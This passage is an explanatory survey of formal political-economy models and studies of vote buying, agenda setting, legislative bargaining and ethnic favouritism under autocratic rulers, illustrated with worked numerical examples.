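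### Buying more votes than necessary

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that buying a supermajority can cost less than buying a bare majority if the buyers move in turn and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. Almost all earlier formal models had predicted or assumed that buyers would stop at a bare majority.

Suppose a proposal needs *m* votes, a bare majority, and the legislators don't mind which way they vote. The first buyer bribes *m* + *k* of them to vote for it. A rival then tries to defeat it and is willing to spend up to *W*. Legislators without a bribe will side with the rival for a penny. If the rival wins back *k* of the others, the first buyer still has *m* votes, so the rival has to win back *k* + 1. The rival would pick the cheapest ones, so the first buyer should pay everyone the same and leave no weak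 spot. To make the attack too expensive, each bribe has to be *W*/(*k* + 1), and the total cost is

(*m* + *k*) × *W*/(*k* + 1)

The table shows the cost for a legislature of 101 members when the rival is willing to spend 100. In the last column, each member also wants 10 for voting against their own inclination.

| Members bribed | Members the rival must win back | Bribe per indifferent member | Total if members are indifferent | Total if each wants 10 more |
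|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 100 | 5,100 | 5,610 |
| 52 | 2 | 50 | 2,600 | 3,120 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 72 | 22 | 4.5 | 327 | 1,047 |
| 101 | 51 | 2 | 198 | 1,208 |

If the first buyer bribes only a bare majority, the rival can spend all 100 on one member, so each of them needs a bribe of 100. Bribing one more member halves each bribe, because the rival then has to split the 100 between two members. If the first buyer bribes all 101 members, the rival has to win over 51. The bribes to those 51, about half the members, must total 100, so the first buyer spends about 200 in all.

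Reluctant members each want extra payment, so bribing all of them is no longer cheapest. In the last column, the cheapest coalition has 72 members. It would be larger against a richer rival, with 95 members if the rival could spend 400. A bare majority would be cheapest against the original rival only if each member wanted more than 2,500 for their reluctance. This is because bribing a 52nd member saves 2,550 on the other bribes but costs 50 plus whatever that member wants for their reluctance. Groseclose and Snyder likewise concluded that bare majorities should be rare, although Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in their condition for when bare majorities occur.

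A first buyer who values the proposal at less than 198 does best to offer nothing, even to indifferent members. The rival then wins for almost nothing, so someone willing to spend 100 can defeat someone willing to spend 190. If the first buyer pays, the legislators receive far more than the neighbours did, but the amount depends on the rival's resources, not on the harm to the legislators. Suppose each legislator would lose 6 if the proposal passed, however they voted, for a total loss of 606. The first buyer would still pay 198, because no single vote can change the outcome when all 101 legislators have taken the bribe.

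### Do buyers behave this way?

The order of moves is the most disputed assumption. Grossman and Helpman objected in 2001 that nothing stops a second interest group from approaching legislators at the same time as the first. Groseclose and Snyder gave two arguments for having the buyers move in sequence. A new proposal has to beat the status quo, whose defenders can wait to see the other side's offers before making their own. Some coalitions also have to hold together over several sessions, which gives opponents time to counterattack. The second argument also applies to a ruler who needs the army's loyalty for years and cannot know when a rival will approach the officers.

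Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, report what they describe as the first empirical test of the model. Participants played two lobbies competing for seven legislators, whose votes followed a fixed rule. In every scenario, most legislators slightly preferred the status quo. The first lobby did buy more than a bare majority, and most of the predicted effects of the lobbies' wealth and the legislators' preferences appeared. But the model did not predict very accurately how many legislators a lobby would bribe or how much it would offer them.

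Fehrler and Schneider also had the lobbies make their offers simultaneously, which makes the game much harder to solve. Even with three legislators, one scenario had 56 equilibria, all involving randomising. The logic is still similar, since a stronger lobby tends to spread its money widely while a weaker one concentrates it on a few legislators. Most of the results still held, though the original model predicted behaviour less well than when the lobbies took turns.

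The experiment tests whether lobbies understand the incentives, but not how real legislators respond to offers. A large majority in a real parliament is poor evidence of competing buyers, because the proposal may be popular or a single buyer may want a large coalition. In the model with private losses, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that a buyer with no rival should bribe at least 50 per cent more members than the vote requires when members vote simultaneously. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who made offers and in what order.

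### When both sides can keep bidding

The advantage of moving second disappears if the first buyer can respond. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) model two parties that take turns raising their offers to voters and cannot withdraw earlier ones. The bidding stops when each party has had a turn without changing who would win. The result depends on whether the parties pay for votes or make campaign promises. Only the winner has to keep its promises, and voters receive what it promised them however they voted.

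Suppose three voters stand in for a large electorate. The first prefers X by an amount worth 30, the second prefers X by 20, and the third prefers Y by 10. Winning is worth 25 to X and 40 to Y.

If the parties can only make campaign promises, Y first has to promise the second voter slightly more than 20 to gain a majority. X wins the voter back by promising a penny, and Y adds a penny or so. Y owes nothing if it loses, so it keeps bidding until it has to stop at 40, when X has promised only about 20. X therefore wins, although winning is worth less to X, and the second voter gets 20.

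Now suppose the parties buy votes directly. Each names a price at which it will buy up to two votes, and must pay for any votes it gets even if it loses. Y could pay up to 20 for each of two votes, while X could pay only 12.50 each. X foresees that it would lose and still have to pay one voter, so it doesn't bid. Y then buys two votes for a penny each. The result leaves the voters a combined 40 worse off, before counting the two pennies they receive.

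So voters' preferences affect the result if the parties make promises, but not if they buy votes. Even with promises, only voters near the middle matter. If the first voter preferred X by 300 instead of 30, neither the winner nor the payments would change. If the parties have limited budgets, the budgets replace the values of 25 and 40, and when the parties buy votes, the one with the larger budget wins.

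Dekel and colleagues assume that voters who sell their votes ignore the chance of being pivotal. This is reasonable for a large electorate, where a few unpredictable voters make that chance negligible, though it would be odd for three people. The assumption that the weaker party knows it is weaker matters more. The cheap outcome can still occur when there is a little uncertainty about what winning is worth to the other side, but Dekel and colleagues think there are probably other equilibria in which voters receive substantial sums and even the loser pays.

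Legislators often care about how they vote because their constituents are watching. An earlier draft, *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004), finds that in this case, with large enough budgets, a preference worth 2 helps a party about as much as 1 in cash. This is because a party that outbids its rival for a legislator gives the rival its money back to spend on someone else.

In one of the draft's examples, X has 100 to spend and Y has 80. Two of three legislators lean very slightly towards X, and the third would want about 30 to vote for X. Y offers 55 to the first and 25 to the third. X should respond by buying the third legislator for 56, which frees only 25 of Y's money. If Y then offers that 25 to the second legislator, X can match it and win. Winning back the first legislator would be slightly cheaper, at 55, but it would free 55 of Y's money. Y could then offer that 55 to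 the second legislator, and X, with only 45 left, couldn't afford to win back anyone.

Some historical evidence fits the prediction that votes are cheap when buyers pay for them directly. Dekel and colleagues cite Anderson and Tollison, who argued in 1990 that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot but that the sums were quite small. Anderson and Tollison also argued that the end of vote buying contributed to the rise in social spending, as one would expect if parties had to turn to promises instead. But Britain was also extending the vote to poorer people at the time, which could explain the spending just as well. Dekel and colleagues also note that shares with voting rights usually cost about the same as shares without them. This evidence is weaker because nobody is fighting for control of most companies at any given time.

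### Rivals who stay away

Dal Bó argues that cheap capture of a committee can last even when others who care about the decision could make better offers, if entering the contest is even slightly costly.

Suppose the sale is worth 30 to the developer, and preventing it is worth 20 to the conservation society. If both made offers, the developer would outbid the society, which would gain nothing. The society therefore won't spend even 10 pence on approaching the neighbours. Without competition, the developer pays three pennies, although the society would have been willing to pay 20. The developer's ability to outbid the society is an off-path threat, meaning that it deters the society without being used.

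This requires the society to be almost sure it would lose. If it sees a 1 in 20 chance that the developer will drop out early and leave it with a gain of 10, entering is worth 50 pence on average, and it will enter. The developer must also be able to respond. In Groseclose and Snyder's model the first buyer can't respond, so a small entry cost makes little difference. If the rival in the legislature of 101 has to spend 40 of its 100 to enter, it has 60 left for bribes, and protecting the coalition still costs 119 instead of 198.

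Often no rival buyer appears, because the many people who would lose from a decision free ride instead of organising a counteroffer. Dekel and colleagues conclude in their 2004 draft that a market for votes is likely to favour small groups of wealthy people and others with close enough ties to overcome free riding. They also describe a way for voters to fund the parties so that the side with more to gain overall nearly always wins. Voters donate in turn over several rounds until a round brings in nothing new, so one voter's decision to give nothing can end the collection and lose the election. Dekel and colleagues call features of this procedure artificial, and it would be hard to run with millions of people.

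If the losers do organise but remain poor, they raise the price only a little. In the legislature of 101 indifferent members, the first buyer must spend about 2 to defeat a rival who has 1 to spend.

A first buyer who expects the rival to learn of the bribes only after the vote can ignore the rival. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the news gets out in time for the rival to respond. The buyer can spend 198 to be safe, or spend almost nothing and risk losing. If the proposal is worth 1,000, the risk costs 100 on average, so the buyer should take it. If the proposal is worth 3,000, the risk costs 300, and the buyer should pay for protection. Secrecy helps this buyer, whereas the ruler who approached three groups in turn wanted everyone to see who had signed.

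Finally, the two buyers can collude. The first buyer would have to pay the legislators 198 to keep out a rival who values victory at 100. Paying the rival 101 to stay away and buying the votes for a penny each costs less. A first buyer who values the proposal at only 150 could not afford the 198 and would lose an open contest, but can afford to pay off the rival. In both cases, the two buyers keep money that competition might have brought the legislators. The first buyer should pay the rival only after the vote, because the rival could otherwise take the 101 and then outbid the first buyer for legislators who had sold their votes for a penny.

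A ruler can make a similar deal by giving a competitor an office that he keeps only while he stays loyal. Mobutu may have had this in mind when he made Nguza Karl-i-Bond an ambassador, because as an exile with friends abroad, Nguza might have found the money to make offers to Mobutu's own officials.

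## Unstable majorities and the power to set the agenda

The buyers in the last section paid for votes with their own money. A ruler who decides what people vote on may not need to spend any, because two groups will often vote to take money from a third. The ruler can propose this several times, with a different victim each time.

Suppose groups A, B and C hold 30 units each, and any proposal that two of them support takes effect. The ruler starts with no units, but only the ruler decides what the groups vote on.

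| | A | B | C | Ruler | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | B and C |

Each proposal gives two groups 1 more than they had and takes everything from the third. After three votes the ruler has 87 of the 90. All three groups would now vote to return to the original division, but the ruler doesn't let them vote on it.

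### Why no division is safe

The four divisions in the table form a *majority cycle*, in which each defeats the one before it and the first defeats the last. Cycles can also occur without a ruler. If the groups bargain over the 90 themselves, A and B may agree to take 45 each. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40, after which B can offer C 45, and so on. A majority can defeat any division of a fixed sum, because at least one group must hold something and the other two can vote to share it. Even equal shares of 30 lose to a division of 45, 45 and 0.

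The *core* is the set of options that no majority would vote to replace. When three groups divide money by majority vote, the core is empty.

Other decisions are more stable. Suppose the groups disagree only about the tax rate, their favourite rates are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and each prefers rates closer to its favourite. Then 20 per cent defeats every other rate, because the first two groups prefer it to any higher rate and the last two prefer it to any lower one. This is an example of Duncan Black's median voter theorem. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains the theorem and its limits. With two issues, a policy that defeats every other exists only if the voters' favourite policies happen to balance, for example in pairs on exactly opposite sides of one voter's favourite.

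McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that without this balance, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one that everybody likes less than the starting point. The proof assumes that voters always prefer the policy closer to their favourite. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences.

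Miller's explanation of the theorem uses *median lines*, which have no more than half of the voters' favourite policies on either side. If the favourites balance, all median lines meet at one point. Otherwise they pass through a central region, and the smallest circle that touches them all is the *yolk*. For any policy, there is a median line that has both the policy and the yolk's centre on the same side. Most voters' favourites lie on or beyond that line, so a majority would accept a move to a policy on the other side that is almost as far from the line. The new policy is farther from the centre than the old one. The agenda setter can repeat this until the policy is so remote that a majority would prefer almost anything to it, including the setter's own favourite.

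A single vote can move the policy away from the centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1 and the setter's favourite is 20 farther from the centre than the starting point, the setter needs at least ten votes, and the proposals may have to swing far from one side to the other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) therefore argue in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that outcomes will probably stay near the centre when the yolk is small.

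Feld and colleagues also list the other conditions a setter needs for complete control. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different. The status quo must come up at the start of the voting, not at the end. Voters must support any improvement, however small, and judge each proposal without considering what the setter will propose next. The ruler's three proposals depend above all on this last condition, since A would be unlikely to vote for 31 if it expected to end up with nothing.

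### Voters who look ahead

Suppose the ruler has to announce the three proposals in advance, and the groups work backwards from the last vote. The third proposal would defeat the second but lose to the first. If the second proposal passed, the third would pass too, leaving A with 0 and B with 1. A and B both prefer to keep their 31, so the second and third proposals fail, and the ruler ends up with 28.

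The ruler can do better with a different list. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that, against voters who look ahead, a setter with a fixed list can obtain only options that are at most two majority votes away from the status quo. The best of these leaves the ruler with 57. To obtain it, the ruler announces a vote on 32, 0 and 1, followed by a vote on 31, 31 and 0. C accepts 1 in the first vote because, if that proposal fails, the second will pass and leave C with nothing. A also votes for the first proposal because it offers 32 instead of 31. Once the first proposal has passed, the second fails.

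*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, instead of announcing all the proposals in advance. This gives the setter more flexibility but makes threats harder, because the setter can't commit to a proposal that would later be unattractive. If everyone knows there will be three votes, the ruler gets 87 again.

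With only one vote left, the ruler would offer 31, 31 and 0, the cheapest proposal that two groups prefer to 30 each. With two votes left, the groups know that rejecting the first proposal would lead to this result. The ruler therefore only has to steer them to something that two of them prefer to it, such as 32, 0 and 1. With three votes left, a rejection would lead to 32, 0 and 1, and B and C both prefer 0, 1 and 2. (This assumes everyone expects the ruler to favour A over B when either would do.)

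The ruler can make the same three proposals as in the original example, but now B and C vote for all of them and A votes against all of them. C supports the first proposal, even though it would give C nothing, because C expects to end up with 2 instead of 1. A opposes even the proposal that would give it 32. B and C would each much rather keep 30, but rejecting the first proposal wouldn't secure that outcome, because the ruler would have two more votes in which to divide them.

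| Do the groups look ahead? | How the ruler makes proposals | Ruler's final share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No | The three in the example | 87 |
| Yes | The same three, announced in advance | 28 |
| Yes | The best list announced in advance | 57 |
| Yes | One at a time, with three votes in total | 87 |
| Yes | One at a time, with no last vote | 28 |

The last row shows why a deadline matters. Once A and B have 31 each, A would refuse an offer of 32, because the ruler could later take all of it with the help of B and C. (A later section discusses coalitions held together by this kind of fear.) If everyone knows which vote is the last, the final offer is believable because the ruler cannot betray anyone afterward. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter gains from creating a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis or tying a proposal to the date by which the legislature must raise the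 government debt limit.

### When the setter gets everything

Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. With enough rounds of voting before the deadline, the setter obtains their favourite outcome, or comes arbitrarily close to it, if and only if the decision is manipulable.

Dividing money meets this condition whenever no voter has a veto, because the setter can take one voter's share, keep part of it and give the rest to everyone else. The number of rounds of voting needed is *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of voters and *q* the number who must agree. In a committee of nine, the setter needs three rounds if five members must agree, five if seven must agree, and nine if eight must agree. If all nine must agree, the setter cannot make any member worse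 off than under the status quo.

The tax decision is not manipulable on its own. If the rate is already 20 per cent, a ruler who wants 60 per cent cannot find a higher rate that two groups prefer. But the ruler can make the decision manipulable by bundling the tax with cash payments. Adding other policy issues also makes it manipulable in nearly all cases, once there are at least three issues in total.

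This seems to contradict Feld and colleagues, who expect moderate outcomes when voters largely agree. In the model of Ali and colleagues, an extreme setter gets their favourite policy even when voters have similar views. But this may take many rounds of voting, and Feld and colleagues doubt that real agendas are long enough. If the setter can also propose payments, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires at most a two-thirds majority. A ruler who can propose payments is therefore more dangerous than one who can only propose policies.

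Other work also suggests that looking ahead gives voters limited protection. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that earlier theory considered only one kind of agenda, and that setters have more influence over strategic voters when all the kinds common in parliaments are allowed. The setter doesn't always need to know the voters' preferences, either. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a setter who keeps making proposals until the voters accept one. If everyone is very patient and the voters all have equally precise, almost perfect private information, the setter can do as well as one who knows everything. Requiring more votes to pass a proposal can even help this setter.

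There is some evidence that real agenda setters have unusual power, though not that they are dictators. Ali and colleagues cite studies by Berry and Fowler, who found that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with authority over procedure.

### Taking turns to propose

A ruler may also have to share the right to make proposals. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) model *n* members who divide a sum of 1 by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the game ends if it passes. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. Members receive nothing until a proposal passes, and they discount the payment by a factor δ for each round of delay.

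Before the next proposer is known, each member can expect 1/*n* on average, which is worth δ/*n* today. A member therefore accepts any offer of at least δ/*n*. With an odd number of members, the proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 other votes, buys them at this price and offers the remaining members nothing. The proposer keeps

1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

With three perfectly patient members, the proposer's share is two thirds. If they divide 90, the proposer takes 60, one partner gets 30 and the third member gets nothing. If δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps 63. In a very large legislature of patient members, the proposer still keeps about half.

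The core is still empty here, but the first majority holds because its decision is final. The excluded member would offer the partner 31 but gets no chance. If another member could amend the proposal before the vote, the proposer might include more people and keep less.

The formula assumes that members do not reward or punish each other for earlier behaviour. Without this assumption, almost any division can be an equilibrium if there are enough sufficiently patient members. The partner's 30 also depends on the chance of becoming the next proposer. Ali and colleagues cite a result by Duggan and Ma in which a single person who makes all the proposals takes almost everything. They also cite their own earlier work, in which the first of several proposers can take everything if members can partly predict who will have power next, because members who expect no power have less reason to wait.

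### Why real majorities last longer

Parliaments do not constantly replace their budgets, although some majority would nearly always gain from a change. One reason is that their rules keep many proposals from reaching a vote. If members vote on one issue at a time, for example, the middle position on each issue can survive even though a majority would prefer some package that changes two issues together. In the 30-30-30 example, a rule that each vote may change only one group's holding would prevent the ruler from rewarding A and B for robbing C. British and American procedure also normally puts the status quo to the vote last, according to Feld and colleagues. The ruler's final proposal then has to defeat the original division of 30 each, so the ruler can get at most 28.

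Parties can protect their members too. If A and B commit to supporting only what benefits both, the ruler can still offer them 31 each and leave C with nothing, but cannot go any further. The ruler then gets 28 instead of 87. Only a party that includes all three groups would protect C. Party discipline also has to be strong enough to stop A from leaving when the ruler offers it more. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken a setter in general.

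Groups that deal with each other every year can punish desertion. Suppose each receives 30 a year, and the first successful proposal destroys their trust for good, leaving them with an average of 1 in every later year. The ruler can offer two groups at most 45 each in the first year. With a discount factor of δ, refusing is worth 30/(1 − δ) to each group and accepting is worth 45 + δ/(1 − δ), so they refuse if δ is above about 0.34. This requires much less patience than most people have from one year to the next, but each group must also expect the others to refuse.

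Finally, people may value an existing arrangement for its own sake, or think a gain of 1 is not worth the trouble. If each group will vote for a change only when it gains at least 10, the ruler can propose 40, 40 and 0, then 50, 0 and 10, and then 0, 10 and 20. This leaves the ruler with 60 if the groups do not look ahead. If each group requires a gain of more than 15, the equal division is in the core, because the ruler would have to give two groups more than the whole 90 between them to win even the first vote.

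### How much proposers take in experiments

The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) finds that proposers in the laboratory usually take more than their partners but much less than Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, even after playing many times. In a committee of five patient members, the model predicts that the proposer will take 60 per cent and two partners will get 20 per cent each. If the partners insisted on equal shares within the majority, the proposer would get only a third.

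Partners do reject small shares, and *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) attributes the proposers' weakness to this. Such rejections are also a problem for the ruler in the 30-30-30 example, since B gives up only 1 by rejecting the third proposal, while the ruler loses 30. In another experiment in the survey, however, about 90 per cent of votes fitted the theory that people accept any offer worth at least as much to them as continuing. Both findings could be true if proposers rarely make stingy offers because they expect them to be rejected.

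Procedural rules have roughly the predicted effect. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared committees that voted on each proposal immediately with committees that could amend it first. Allowing amendments led to longer delays and more equal divisions, while immediate votes increasingly produced bare majorities.

Communication can help the proposer. Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees message each other before the proposal. Under majority rule, most conversations were private, and members competed for a place in the majority by telling the proposer how little they would accept. The proposers' shares rose significantly. When everyone had to agree, most messages were public and often concerned fairness, and the divisions became more equal. Talking helps groups that want to resist together in a stag hunt, but under majority rule it helped the proposer find the members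 who would accept the least.

Some experiments more closely resemble a continuing political system, because each year's division of the budget remains in force if the next proposal fails. One theoretical prediction is that each successive proposer will take the whole budget. In an experiment by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, this almost never happened when members couldn't communicate. Most divisions gave something to all three members, and fewer than a third relied on a bare majority. Private messages raised that share to nearly half, and public messages almost eliminated bare majorities.

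In most of these experiments, chance decides who proposes next, so we can learn little from them about a ruler who keeps the agenda. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman compared random selection with a rule that lets proposers keep their position as long as a majority supports them. In theory, the two rules should produce the same results if members ignore the past. But members who could keep the position held it for long stretches and became much richer than the others, whereas most divisions were equal when chance selected the proposer each time. The lasting proposers tended to keep the same partners and pay them the same shares, unlike the ruler in the 30-30-30 example, who robs one partner after another.

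## Supporters who fear the other group more than their own ruler

The proposers who lasted in the previous experiment kept their partners by paying them. A ruler may keep supporters even while making them poorer, if they expect to do worse under someone else. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel, 2007) uses this idea to explain why many poor Africans supported presidents who were robbing them. In the model, a ruler depends on the support of one ethnic group. If that group withdraws its support, the ruler falls, but power may then pass to the other group.

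Suppose a well-behaved successor from the supporters' own group would leave each of them 60, a ruler from the rival group would leave them 10, and removing the present ruler brings in the rival with probability 0.6. Removal is then worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 on average, so the supporters tolerate any ruler who leaves them at least 30. If the rival would leave them nothing, they tolerate a ruler who leaves them as little as 24. If the rival would leave them 10 but came in with a probability of only 0.2, they would insist on at least 50.

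This assumes that the successor from their own group would behave well. If the supporters expect any such successor to take as much as the present ruler, removing him can only leave them no better off or bring in the rival. They then accept anything above 10.

### How much the ruler can take

In Padró i Miquel's model, every successor is as greedy as the present ruler. Groups A and B specialise in different activities, such as growing coffee and growing rice. When the ruler comes from A, the players move in this order in each period:

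1. The ruler announces a tax on each activity and the amount of patronage, such as government jobs, for each group.
2. Group A decides whether to support the ruler.
3. Members of both groups can switch to the other activity to avoid a high tax.
4. If A supports the ruler, the policy takes effect and A is likely to stay in power. If not, the ruler falls, nobody pays taxes or receives patronage for one period, and B has a better chance of taking over.

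Group A supports the ruler if

tax − value of patronage ≤ δ × (*q* − *r*) × (*V*ₒ − *V*ᵣ)

The left side is what the ruler takes from each supporter, minus patronage. On the right, δ is the discount factor, *q* is the probability that A stays in power if it keeps the ruler, and *r* is the probability that A stays in power if it removes the ruler. *V*ₒ is the value to a member of A of starting the next period under a ruler from A, and *V*ᵣ is the value of starting it under a ruler from the rival group. The ruler takes as much as the condition allows.

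For example, suppose the groups are equally large, and people earn 100 per period in their own activity but only 90 in the other. The ruler can then tax B's activity by 10 more than A's before B's members switch. If the ruler also gives A's members patronage worth 20 each and B's members none, A's members are 30 per period better off than B's. Suppose A is sure to stay in power if it keeps its ruler, but B takes power with probability 0.6 if A removes the ruler. With a discount factor of 0.6, losing 30 in every later period is equivalent to losing 45 today. The expected loss from removing the ruler is therefore 27, so the ruler can take 27 from each supporter.

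A restrained ruler would treat both groups alike. If spending 5 per person on public services gives each person benefits worth 10, everybody ends up with 105.

| | Ruler's own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained ruler | 105 | 105 |
| Ruler who relies on fear | 73 | 43 |

Both groups, including the one that keeps the ruler in office, are worse off than under the restrained ruler. The ruler collects 47 from each supporter and returns 20 as patronage, and collects 57 from each member of B.

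The patronage is also wasteful. If an extra benefit is worth 1 to each supporter, the ruler can raise the tax on A by 1 without losing support, and can then raise the tax on B by 1 too. Only half the population receives the benefit, but everybody pays for it. The ruler therefore keeps spending until an extra 1 spent on patronage is worth only 0.5 to the supporter who receives it.

Patience hurts the subjects in this model, because people who care more about the future are more afraid of many years under the rival. With a discount factor of 0.75, the supporters would be left with 46 and the others with 16. In the model where the kleptocrat bribed one group after a challenge, patience protected the subjects.

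As in the model of the kleptocrat, each group acts as one and the ruler has no army to stop it. The supporters can also choose from any number of replacements. But the ruler benefits because the succession is uncertain and because B's leaders cannot believably promise to treat A well, a problem covered in the next section. A succession can move power between groups without violence, as it did in Kenya. When President Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, died in 1978, his vice president Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded him as the constitution required, and Kalenjins replaced Kikuyus throughout the state.

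### How fear spreads

Fear in one group also allows the other group's rulers to take more. Suppose A's members plant more coffee trees, which are useless for growing rice, so they would earn only 80 in the other activity. A ruler from B could then tax them more heavily. Because A's members fear this, their own ruler can leave them with about 67 instead of 73.

The ruler can now raise the tax on B as well, which leaves B's members about 37 instead of 43 whenever A is in power. This makes them more afraid of losing power, so a ruler from B can leave them only 70 instead of 73, even though their own work has not changed.

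Rulers can also create fear by mistreating the other group. Padró i Miquel cites Samuel Doe's regime in Liberia, which the Krahn, Doe's own group, dominated and which committed atrocities against others. Ordinary Krahn gained little from the regime but defended it because they expected revenge against all Krahn if it fell. He interprets the Rwandan genocide of 1994 partly in the same way. The Hutu regime faced both Tutsi rebels and moderate Hutu who complained about corruption. The regime drew much of the Hutu population into the killing, which made them dread a Tutsi government.

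The groups could escape if each removed its own ruler for robbing the other. In the example, a ruler from A could offer A's members at most 115, for one period, for accepting the robbery of B. If they accept, trust between the groups collapses and they get 73 in every later period. If they remove the ruler, they get 100 in this period and 105 in every later one, whichever group is in power. With a discount factor of 0.6, removal is worth 257.5 to them and accepting is worth 224.5. But this works only as long as they trust B's members to remove a ruler from B who robs A.

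### Why ethnic identity marks the line

A's members would have less to fear from a change of power if they could join B afterward. Suppose the rival ruler in the opening comparison leaves his own group 60, and joining that group costs 20. A's members would then get 40 under the rival instead of 10, and would remove any ruler who left them less than 48.

Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the theory of ethnic conflict*, argue that political conflicts so often follow ethnic lines because ethnicity makes it easier to exclude outsiders. A group that seizes a country's land, minerals or government jobs has to keep others from claiming a share, and skin colour, language and religion are hard to change or hide. A group can also use an artificial marker, such as party membership, but outsiders may find it easier to acquire.

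In an example based on their model, 100 people belong to two equal groups, and each person earns 100. They also share an income of 4,000 from a mine, so everyone has 140. If group A seizes the mine, the conflict destroys 10 per cent of all income. If nobody can change groups, A's members would get 162 each by seizing the mine, so they do.

Now suppose members of B can pass as members of A, for instance by moving away and changing their names, at a cost of half of what they earn. They will do so until 80 people share the mine's income. A's original members would then get only 135 each, so they are better off not seizing the mine. Seizing it benefits them only if passing costs more than about 56 per cent of earnings.

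A richer mine can make conflict less likely. If passing as a member of A costs 70 per cent of earnings, A would seize a mine that yields 4,000 but not one that yields 8,000, because all of B would pay to join A if it held the richer mine.

Ethnic markers are often unreliable. Caselli and Coleman describe an experiment by Habyarimana and colleagues in which Ugandans tried to guess people's ethnicity from digital images. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognised about 70 per cent of fellow Baganda but mistook about 20 per cent of non-Baganda for Baganda. Some pairs of groups were easier to tell apart than others.

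Other studies have found that divisions between languages that separated long ago predict conflict, while divisions between languages that separated more recently do not. This fits the theory, since a more distantly related language is harder to learn well enough to pass as a member of the other group. But groups with very different languages may also want different things from the government, which could cause conflict even if nobody tried to pass.

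### Coups and civil wars

In Padró i Miquel's model, the ruler loses nothing by excluding B, because B tries to take power in any case. In reality, the ruler can often choose between sharing power with a rival group and shutting it out. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, argues that both options are dangerous. Rivals inside the government share control of the army and the police, which they can use in a coup, and neither side can be sure that the other won't strike first. If the ruler expels the rivals, they find it harder to stage a coup, but they may start a civil war.

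A ruler may prefer a higher risk of civil war to sharing power with rivals. Suppose that sharing power carries an 8 per cent risk per year of losing office in a coup. Excluding the rivals lowers this to 1 per cent but creates a 12 per cent yearly risk of a rebellion, which has a one in four chance of success. The ruler's total risk of losing power falls from 8 to about 4 per cent a year, while the population faces a much greater danger of war.

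Roessler tested the argument with data on which ethnic groups held power in sub-Saharan Africa and on the ethnicity of people who planned coups and rebellions. Rulers were more likely to expel the allies who had helped them gain power than to expel other groups in the government. In the first three years after their expulsion, these former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than while they were at the top of the regime. Expulsion may not have caused all of this increase, because rulers are most likely to expel allies who are already turning against them.

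Strong rivals may be too dangerous to exclude from power. According to *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, a review of Roessler's 2016 book, power-sharing and coups are more likely, and rebellions less likely, when both the government and its challengers can mobilise strong forces.

### Evidence of favouritism

In *The Value of Democracy*, Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015) studied road building in Kenya's 41 districts from 1963 to 2011. In nearly every district, one ethnic group made up more than half of the population. Over the whole period, districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice as much road spending as their population would predict. After Moi succeeded Kenyatta, spending per head in Kalenjin districts rose from about half the national average to almost three times the average.

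The bias depended on the political system. Under autocracy, the president's districts had an estimated advantage of 1.7 times the national average per head. Under democracy it was 0.4 times, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The president's character is unlikely to explain the difference, because Kenyatta and Moi each governed under both systems. Kenya became a one-party state in 1969, during Kenyatta's presidency, and allowed other parties again in the early 1990s, during Moi's. Burgess and colleagues also simulated a road network that prioritised links between large, nearby towns, and found that it would not have favoured the presidents' districts.

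Favouritism also exists outside Africa. In *Ethnic Favoritism*, De Luca, Hodler and colleagues (2018) used satellite images of night lights to estimate economic activity in about 140 countries from 1992 to 2013. A region became 7 to 10 per cent brighter when a member of its main ethnic group led the country, which corresponds to about 2 to 3 per cent more output. Regions did not become brighter in the two years before one of their own took power, so growing prosperity probably did not bring the leader to office.

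The difference in brightness also appeared in democracies, unlike the bias in Kenyan road building. One reason may be that the lights reflect many kinds of policy, and a government that has to share out roads fairly can still favour its own group in other ways. Leaders may also favour their own group in order to win elections. In *Ethnic Conflicts & the Informational Dividend*, Laurent-Lucchetti, Rohner and Thoenig argue that an autocrat in a divided country may choose to hold elections, because a legitimately elected ruler can take more of the country's income.

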